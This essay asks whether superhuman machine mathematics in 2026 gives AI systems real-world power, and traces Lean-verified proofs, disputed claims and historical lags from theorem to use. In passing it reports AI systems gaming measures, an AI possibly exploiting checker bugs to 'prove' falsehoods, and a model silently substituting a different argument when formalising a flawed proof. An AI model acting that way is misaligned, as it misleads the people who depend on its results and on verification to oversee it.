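# Would superhuman mathematics give an AI system real-world power?

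## The question, and the steps between a theorem and its use

Superhuman mathematics is the ability of a machine to prove theorems well beyond the reach of the best human mathematicians. The idea was hypothetical for most of the history of artificial intelligence, but it became much less so in the autumn of 2026. On October 6 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 papers by one of its internal models and sorted them into 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, as a mathematician notes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model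 Claude, and outside experts confirmed it by computer within a day.

What anyone could do with such a machine outside mathematics is a separate question, and so far little there has visibly changed. The Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to have immediate applications, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects no new technology from it either, though he compares it to knowledge of the atom's structure before nuclear power existed. The clearest practical concern has been over encryption. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that Anthropic published a claimed attack on the mathematics behind some newer ciphers at the end of November, and that a review group of cryptographers found no practical break of the standards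 in use. US security agencies and eight large technology companies nevertheless urged a rapid upgrade of encryption, according to *AI #197* from the newsletter thezvi.

A couple of weeks without visible practical effects are weak evidence either way, because there is usually a lag between a mathematical result and its first practical use. The interesting question is what happens during that lag.

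### What mathematicians do, and what a formal proof adds

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not yet proved. A proof derives the statement step by step from statements already accepted. Once proved, a conjecture is called a theorem. Outsiders hear about the proofs, but mathematicians also invent concepts, choose which questions deserve attention and build theories that connect results.

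In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: someone finds a solution, verifies it, and explains it clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and the result enters the field's standard theory, as taught in textbooks. Tao considers the last stage the slowest and the hardest for AI to speed up. He also thinks many applications only become feasible after it. If he is right, even a large number of correct proofs would still be some way from being useful to an engineer.

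An old example shows how much can depend on the later stages. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula in radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on) solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's roots. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework became fundamental throughout mathematics and science.

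Most proofs are informal. Mathematicians write them for each other and leave out whatever the reader can fill in, including the lines that "everyone in the room already knows" (breakingmath, *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*). An informal proof that the square of an odd number is odd writes the number as 2k + 1, squares it to get 4k² + 4k + 1, and observes that the result is odd. A formal proof has to spell out more because it is written in a language in which a computer can check every step. It must define "odd" (n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1), supply the whole number that makes the square fit this definition, here 2k² + 2k, and justify each piece of algebra by a rule or an earlier theorem. Most AI-generated formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and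 theorems. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines.

A program's acceptance of a file does not settle everything, because the file might prove the wrong statement. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four conditions:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code has to compile.
3. The theorem at the end of the code has to be exactly that statement and not some altered version.
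4. The underlying proof has to be valid. For this the communities ran several independent checkers, in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof.

The Riemann proof met all four, which gives very strong grounds for believing the theorem but almost no help in understanding it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the verification, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians now know the proof is correct without knowing what the proof is.

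Checking of this kind also makes mathematics an unusually good subject for machine training. A learning system needs to make many attempts and get a reliable signal about which ones worked. In most fields that signal is slow, noisy or expensive. In formal mathematics a program provides it, so nobody has to run an experiment and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, points out that a machine working with Lean can try all kinds of approaches without the risk of ending up with a false proof. It can also build up small verified results, called lemmas, and use them to prove a large one. Outsiders do not know how many strategies failed on the way to the Riemann proof.

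In a fixed formal system, a program can list every possible proof, shortest first, and will eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. This search is usually hopelessly slow, and it may never stop if no proof exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof exists. A trained model, as Klainerman describes it, shortens the search by suggesting promising approaches and useful intermediate steps. It does not remove the limit that Church and Turing found.

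The same feature has a drawback. Training rewards correctness because the checker can measure it, but a proof can pass every check without teaching its readers anything. Tao warns that AI systems are unusually good at scoring well on a measure without delivering what people wanted from it.

### From a theorem to leverage

Leverage is the ability to change outcomes outside mathematics by reading secrets, earning money, building devices or gaining military advantage. Its holder might be a company, a government or, in the scenarios that worry AI safety researchers, the AI system itself. In each case, mathematical ability has to pass through the same five links to become leverage.

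1. A theorem. Someone proves a statement that bears on the practical problem.
2. A method. The theorem, or its proof, yields a procedure that people did not have before.
3. A working implementation. The procedure runs on real machines, at the sizes that matter, within a tolerable time and budget.
4. Access to a real target or market. The holder can get at the encrypted messages, the factory, the laboratory or the trading venue.
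5. An effect that rivals cannot quickly copy. Otherwise the gain soon spreads to everyone, or the other side repairs the weakness.

The Riemann hypothesis mostly stops at the second link. Mathematicians already assumed it was true and had proved hundreds of results on that assumption, so a program that relied on one of them ran equally well before and after the proof. New techniques in the proof could still be useful, but somebody has to extract them first. Tao's early verdict, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, was that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. A theorem can also fail to supply a method because it proves that a fast procedure exists without showing what it is.

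Anthropic's attack on newer ciphers gets further but stops at the third link. It describes a procedure, but one that needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has built. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) assumes for the sake of discussion that the result is correct, but understands the attack to be impractical even on such a machine.

In medical imaging, all or nearly all of the links between a theorem and its use held. A patient in a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner once had to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s a mathematician, working with statisticians and an electrical engineer, showed that a computer could reconstruct an image from far fewer samples than people had thought necessary. The mathematician, writing for CNA, says this technique, called compressed sensing, is the key to the much shorter scans of modern machines. The theorem gave a method,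 the method worked on real scanners, and hospitals had patients who needed it. The fifth link is doubtful because modern scanners in general have the improvement, which is excellent for patients but gives no single party much power over others.

A route fails if any one of its five links fails, so moderate doubts about each link can make the whole route unlikely to hold. If each link holds with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones held, then all five hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.5 per link, the figure is about 0.03. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

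However, mathematics might lead to power through codebreaking, faster algorithms, physics, engineering, AI research or finance, and only one of these routes has to work. If the six routes were independent and each had a 0.33 chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 0.91. If each had a 0.03 chance, it would be about 0.17. Independence is a generous assumption, since a shortage of computing hardware, for example, could block several routes at once. Even so, a sceptic has to find a weak link in every route.

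### Two positions

One view starts from how much depends on mathematics. A cipher is safe only while nobody has a fast solution to the problem behind it. The time and memory a computation needs depend on the algorithm, and physical theories consist of equations. On this view, a machine that masters mathematics would make progress in every field that depends on it at the same time, including fields where nobody had thought to look. Alpöge wrote that what he saw while working on the Riemann proof was "one dawn across science of something far greater".

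Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, makes the computing part of the argument more specific. He wrote just after OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have answered decades-old questions about how fast basic computations can possibly be done. He argues that AI that can prove some tasks have no fast algorithm will also find fast algorithms that nobody expected, and that some of those will break ciphers now in use. This is a forecast, but as a theoretical computer scientist he is well placed to make it.

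There is early evidence from physics as well. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected unpublished research problems that would each take a leading specialist about a day. In September the best models solved about 60% of them. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that by the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. The result is hard to dismiss because the models could not have memorised the answers, but the problems were ones a physicist can finish at a desk.

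Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about human extinction, makes a different argument for spread beyond mathematics, one that does not depend on the theorems being useful. In remarks that appear in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi), he claims that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes building better AI. If he is right, the Riemann proof matters as a sign of what the training process can do, even though the hypothesis has no practical use.

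The opposing position holds that mathematical insight is seldom the bottleneck. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, framed the general issue as one of marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a little more intelligence adds to a task that may be limited by data, hardware, institutions or the laws of physics. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also belongs on this side. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

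Biology is perhaps the clearest case. Neuroskeptic expects quick gains in physics, but observes that a lack of proofs almost never holds up progress in the biological and social sciences. Even physics has a similar limit. A theoretical physicist argues in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that a consistent theory may describe a universe other than ours. Humans already have string theory and loop quantum gravity but no experiment to choose between them, so a machine that produced another theory would only add to the list of candidates.

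Institutions affect the last two steps. Knodel stresses that cryptographers plan for their ciphers to fail, by diversifying them and designing systems so that engineers can replace one. Defenders may therefore switch ciphers before an attacker can turn a new theorem into a tool.

These objections mostly don't apply to Yudkowsky's argument, because a sufficiently capable system might learn to gather data and run experiments for itself. A reply to him has to address how the system is trained. Klainerman asks what loss function (the quantity that training minimises) could have led to calculus, the theory of evolution or quantum mechanics. He thinks that optimisation within a framework supplied by humans does not explain how new frameworks arise. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees, at least about mathematics. He predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman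 at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as at proving theorems. Klainerman calls this forecast irresponsible. The Riemann proof has not yet settled their disagreement. James Maynard of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it was too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

Either side can cite compressed sensing. The scanners, hospitals and patients already existed, and the missing piece was mathematics, as the first position would predict. But the mathematician who tells the story for CNA thinks the discovery depended on asking the right question. He thinks current AI might have sped up the work with humans in the loop, but would not have known to ask that question.

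## How machine provers work and what they have proved

### AlphaProof, a search program with a checker

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a program that looks for proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how it works. AlphaProof is no longer close to the strongest prover, but Google DeepMind has published more detail about its method than OpenAI or Anthropic has about the systems behind the results of 2026.

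Mathematicians have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so the designers were short of practice material. They had a language model translate about a million problems, making many attempts at each, which produced about 80 million Lean statements. Some of the translations were wrong, but this does little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

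The program then has to find proofs. In Lean, it does this by issuing commands, each of which replaces the current goal with one or more simpler goals. In the earlier example of the square of an odd number, n = 2k + 1, and the goal is to find a whole number m for which (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1. The program might try m = k² + k, but the resulting equation is false unless k is 0 or −1, so this attempt fails. It might then try m = 2k² + 2k, which makes the equation true for every k, and a routine algebra command finishes the proof.

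Harder problems need long chains of commands, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. AlphaProof uses a neural network to suggest commands and estimate how close each new goal is to being proved, and it explores the most promising branches. If a command splits the goal in two, the program has to prove both parts. DeepMind adapted the approach from AlphaZero, its earlier program for chess and Go.

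AlphaProof earns a reward only when Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof. The network then trains on the steps that succeeded, which makes it better at the next round of problems. For very hard problems, the system also generates many variants of the target problem, such as special cases, and trains on those before it returns to the original, as Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* explains.

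Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others, whereas contestants get nine hours in all.

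### Provers that write prose

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal performance with a different kind of system, general language models that reason at length in ordinary words. In a post included in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that its model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in natural language. Within a year the time needed had fallen from days to hours, and nobody had to translate the problems.

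A model has more freedom when it writes proofs in prose. It can sketch a strategy, use a concept that nobody has defined in Lean yet, or skip a routine calculation, but no program can tell for certain whether the finished argument is right. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a test called First Proof, made up of ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) offered attempts at all ten. Five appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. That is impressive for research problems, but a reader who doesn't know which five are correct has to check all ten.

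One known way to reduce false proofs and invented references is to have many copies of a model work on the same problem and check each other, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. For one 50-year-old conjecture, OpenAI prompted the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel.

Another remedy is to find the proof in prose and formalise it afterwards. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026 for the results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model found the solutions, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then turned each argument into a Lean proof. OpenAI said the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, took the figure to be $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how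 many other problems it had spent money on without success.

These approaches have started to merge. A participant in the Lean community's Zulip chat (archive, 2025) described research groups that teach language models to write Lean, so that a model can reason in words and have the checker test individual steps as it goes.

### The main claims, July 2024 to December 2026

The table lists the claims that matter most for the rest of the discussion. "Not reported" means that the news accounts and blog posts about the result don't mention a Lean proof, though one may still exist.

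| Date | Claim | Claimant | Lean proof | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2024 | Four of six IMO problems | Google DeepMind | Yes, for AlphaProof's three | Yes |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the IMO | OpenAI; Google | No | Google's by the contest's markers, OpenAI's by former medallists |
| February 20, 2026 | Ten First Proof lemmas | OpenAI | Not reported | Five appeared correct |
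| About August 1, 2026 | Ten open problems | OpenAI | Yes | Not reported |
| September 8, 2026 | Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, with an external force | OpenAI | Yes | Outside experts accept the Lean theorem, but not yet the paper |
| October 6, 2026 | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups | OpenAI | For many, not all | Uneven; OpenAI has retracted some |
| October 26, 2026 | Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |
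| October 26, 2026 | Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |
| October 26, 2026 | Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI | Not reported | No; OpenAI has withheld the proof |
| November 20, 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge (Anthropic), with Claude | Yes | Yes, on November 21 |
| November 20, 2026 | Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge (Anthropic), with Claude | Yes | One outside check, but no joint certification |
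| By November 25, 2026 | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | OpenAI; Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported |
| November 24, 2026 | Exact exponent for matrix multiplication; exact growth rate for Fourier transforms | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |

The claims of October 26 come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI released its proofs on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around, and on ETH, a 1999 conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a certain logic problem must be. It did not release its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, and left it with a committee of five physicists who want to be convinced that it is correct. The last two rows rely on Aaronson, who assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct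 unless he learns otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for a specialist but doesn't confirm the results.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a formal version in Lean.

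OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on the related Euler equations for about 50 hours, then put roughly 10,000 on Navier–Stokes. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, these agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They had a proof after 88 hours, and another model spent 17 more hours formalising it. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

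The proof adds an external force, a smooth push on the fluid, so it doesn't settle whether a fluid left to itself can blow up. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have proved the two that allow a force, known as C and D. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, concludes that the proof seems eligible for the prize, though only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

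There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, working outside his job at Anthropic, had found a blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about their progress. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI does acknowledge that it began its effort after hearing rumours that the pair had solved a related problem, and that they were first to the result on the forced Euler equations.

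Outsiders can't settle who influenced whom. It is clearer that the general approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already developed it. Terence Tao has warned that if laboratories treat famous open problems as benchmarks, mathematicians may stop sharing early ideas of this kind. There had also been a complaint before the Navier–Stokes case. A mathematician named Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI's sphere-packing proof, one of the ten results from the summer, presented as original an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016.

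### Hundreds of results at about three hours each

Nearly all of the results released on October 6 came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly the computing used in three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The Navier–Stokes run, with 10,000 agents over 88 hours, came to as many as 880,000 agent-hours. The units may not match exactly, but the Navier–Stokes proof plainly took several orders of magnitude more computing than a typical result in the October release.

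The release contains 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 groups per 100 problems. A group can contain several related papers. If each of the 722 papers had answered a different problem, the rate would be 18%. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the model may have solved easier problems that OpenAI didn't publish. It could also be lower, because some papers report progress rather than a solution, and some were wrong.

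The failed attempts also add to the time spent per group of results. If every attempt took three hours, the whole exercise took 12,000 hours, or about 32 per group. That is still very little time compared with a human specialist's career.

Some of this is known only from OpenAI's own account. A mathematician cited in Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* advises treating the single-agent claims as unverified because the company has not disclosed the prompts or the amount of computing used for each problem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions to the standard procedure, including a result about the Riemann zeta function whose text a human had edited. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent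 advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing, and to avoid turning results into marketing. OpenAI followed part of this advice by publishing the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October result on the zeta function was already a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function (points where it equals zero) have real part 1/2. The October result ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks this weaker statement has most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

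Alpöge began his main effort on the day of that release, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He reached a breakthrough on November 15 and extended it the next day to the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a whole family of similar functions. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. That proof uses a calculus technique that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many of them the proof needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude contributed.

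The joint certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities covers the classical hypothesis. The generalised version has less support, although one outside check confirmed that the code also proves related generalised statements. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, a reduction of more than 99%. The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

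### What a Lean certificate guarantees

A formal proof that Lean has accepted establishes the formal statement, given Lean's basic assumptions. An outside check of the Riemann proof found that it uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, and two independent checkers accepted the proof in about 28 and 3 minutes.

The checkers can have bugs. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to "prove" something false. The reviewers of the Riemann proof had some protection against this. Two of their checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson also wrote on November 20 that no AI result with a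 Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without a certificate had.

A certificate also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to translate this proof into Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so checking the Lean proof did not reveal the error in the original.

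A model rewrites its Lean draft until the checker accepts it, and the checker tests only whether the draft proves the theorem. So if a step in the prose proof is wrong, the model is likely to replace it with a different argument.

The Lean code for Navier–Stokes also differs from the paper, although in this case the researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper concerns the solution of a simpler equation with an input function F. To control the solution's first m derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on), the lemma requires control of the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean versions require m + 5, which makes them weaker. The paper's proof uses an infinite sum whose terms shrink with the third power of frequency, while the Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink with the fourth power. The Lean code also has a different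 inequality for bounding the effect of pressure, and proves it by a substantially different argument.

OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Aaronson is harsher, dismissing critics who seize on "a minor discrepancy" to deny that famous problems are being solved. He is right about the theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues agree the Lean code establishes. Because the functions involved are smooth, one extra derivative may not matter.

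However, the mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to use the proof, because they would borrow lemmas and techniques from the paper, and the certificate doesn't cover those. Anyone who needs the stronger version of Lemma 8.6 has to check it by hand. The researchers also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This limit applies to the general problem, and people can still check a particular paper against its Lean file, though the researchers found that work slow and delicate.

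### What "superhuman" can fairly mean

The word "superhuman" is easiest to defend for speed. Three hours of computing for a typical publishable result, or six weeks for the Riemann hypothesis, is far faster than any mathematician or department has managed. The case is almost as clear for breadth, because the October release covered number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and theoretical computer science, and no human does research at that level in all of them. But OpenAI chose to publish nothing on most of the 4,000 problems, so a prover with superhuman speed and breadth is still a very long way from one that can prove whatever someone needs.

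The depth of these systems' work is harder to judge. They have solved problems that generations of experts could not, which is a strong argument for depth. Yet the Navier–Stokes proof followed an approach that humans had already developed, and the Riemann proof began with Stepanov's idea and Alpöge's sense of direction. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the limits of approximation, shows signs of more originality. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years trying to prove the conjecture, found that the proof introduces a new and bizarre kind of code, unlike the ones her field had been using (messages in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

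There is little evidence so far that AI systems are superhuman at choosing which questions to ask. People posed the 4,000 problems, and most of the famous results answer questions that mathematicians had asked decades earlier. This may not matter much for real-world power, because a company or government that wants to break a cipher already knows its question. It matters more for discoveries like compressed sensing, where working out what to ask was a large part of the work.

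The systems explain mathematics much less well than a competent human does. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Alpöge released no readable proof, and warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on October 29, mathematicians complained that the laboratories were flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers while keeping other results secret. Kevin Buzzard told them that the laboratories were doing only one part of the job. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and says it will pay for workshops and conferences where people try to understand what its model has proved.

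## How long mathematics has taken to become useful

Even if mathematicians come to understand the machine proofs of 2026, somebody still has to find a use for them. Finding a use for new mathematics has taken from a few months to many centuries. The table gives ten well-known cases. "To order" means that somebody with a practical problem asked for the mathematics, or that the inventor was working on such a problem.

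| Mathematics | First major use | Lag in years | To order? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollonius on conic sections (about 200 BC) | Kepler's elliptical orbits (1609) | About 1,800 | No | No precise observations |
| Euler's theorem (1763) | RSA encryption (1977) | 214 | No | Nobody had the problem |
| Boole's algebra of logic (1854) | Shannon's switching circuits (1937) | 83 | No | Few people knew both subjects |
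| Radon transform (1917) | First patient in a CT scanner (1971) | 54 | No | No computers; few people knew both subjects |
| Wald's sequential analysis (1943) | Inspection of war supplies (by 1945) | At most 2 | Yes | Very little |
| Simplex method (1947) | Blending of aviation fuel (1952) | About 5 | Yes | Slow computers |
| Kalman filter (1960) | Navigation on Apollo 8 (1968) | 8 | Partly | No spacecraft yet |
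| Gallager's error-correcting codes (1962) | Satellite television standard (2003) | 41 | Yes | Slow computers |
| Shor's algorithm (1994) | None yet | 32 so far | No | No large quantum computer |
| Compressed sensing (2006) | Commercial MRI scanners (2017) | 11 | Partly | Testing and approval |

The dates depend on what counts as a use. Conic sections are the curves that a plane cuts from a cone, such as ellipses and parabolas. Diocles, a rough contemporary of Apollonius, already knew that a parabolic mirror focuses sunlight to a point. Radio astronomers used mathematics equivalent to Radon's in the 1950s, well before doctors did. British codebreakers had the RSA method in 1973 but kept it secret. Choosing other milestones would change some of the lags by decades, and the lag for conic sections by far more.

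The starting point matters too, as Euler's theorem shows. For a whole number n, φ(n) is how many of the numbers from 1 to n share no factor with n except 1. If a is a whole number that also shares no factor with n except 1, then a raised to the power φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. RSA uses this to scramble and unscramble messages. If n is 33, which is 3 × 11, then φ(n) is 2 × 10 = 20. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and transmits the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to the 7th power and takes the remainder again, which gives 4. This works because the two steps together raise 4 to the power 3 × 7 = 21, and 4²⁰ leaves remainder 1 by Euler's theorem, so only a single 4 remains. An eavesdropper who knows 33 and 3 still has to factor 33 to find the 7, and real keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long.

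Nobody in 1763 needed this. The need came with computer networks, on which strangers had to exchange secrets. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a kind of cipher with a public key but had no complete example of one. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one within about a year of that proposal, 214 years after the theorem.

### Hardy's forecast

The Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy made the best-known forecast on this subject in *A Mathematician’s Apology* (1940). He observed that no one had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and added that "it seems very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". He reasoned that the useful parts of mathematics were the dull and elementary ones, roughly what a good engineer needs. He thought "real" mathematics, in which he included Einstein's work, had lasting aesthetic value. He concluded that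 a real mathematician's occupation was harmless. Skovsmose discusses this view as a "thesis of innocence" in *Hardy’s deep sigh*.

The forecast held up badly for both relativity and number theory. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had already used Einstein's relation between mass and energy at the end of 1938 to work out how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. The atomic bomb followed in 1945, but its design did not come from relativity, so this example is open to argument. Satellite navigation is a clearer example. The US military launched its first GPS satellite in 1978. Because of relativity, clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so engineers have to correct for the difference. Number theory reached public ciphers 37 years after the forecast, and Polish codebreakers had used another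 branch of pure mathematics, the theory of permutations, against Germany's Enigma machine as early as 1932.

Hardy did hedge his forecast, writing that "Time may change all this" and pointing out that nobody had foreseen the use of matrices and groups in modern physics. The annotator of his essay argues that he never thought beautiful mathematics had to be useless, and so was wrong only about the probability and timing of military uses. That's fair to Hardy's philosophy, but a forecast is about probability and timing. He also defined real mathematics in a way that excluded counterexamples. He admitted that ballistics and aerodynamics served war and needed elaborate technique, but denied that they were real mathematics because they were ugly and dull.

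Hardy was also wrong about his own work when he claimed that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, the least difference to the world. In 1908, a geneticist had asked him a question about inheritance, and he had answered it with a little algebra that he would probably have called trivial. If a fraction q of the copies of a gene are a harmful recessive variant, and people mate at random, then a fraction q² of people have the disease and 2q(1 − q) carry the variant without being ill. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 therefore has a carrier in about every 50 people. Geneticists still use this result.

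Hardy understood number theory as well as anyone alive, but to predict its uses he also had to know what engineers and armies would want decades later. Specialists who now expect the Riemann hypothesis to have no practical use have the same difficulty.

### The theorems nobody retells

Hardy's list of useless subjects also included the theory of aggregates, now called set theory. Most theorems about the sizes of infinite sets still have no practical use, but people rarely write about the cases Hardy got right. They remember the cases where somebody found a use. Because of this survivorship bias, a collection of famous cases cannot show how often mathematics becomes useful. Nine of the ten rows in the table above are successes, but that proportion cannot be used to estimate the success rate of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October.

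The same bias distorts the lags, in two directions. Writers like extreme examples, so ancient curves and eighteenth-century number theory come up more often than routine successes. But recent mathematics with a long lag hasn't had time to become an example at all. Suppose that of a hundred theorems from 1960, ten found a use after 10 years and another ten will find one after 100. Anyone who looked in 2026 would see only the early ten and put the average lag at 10 years, when the true average for the useful theorems is 55. (These numbers are invented.)

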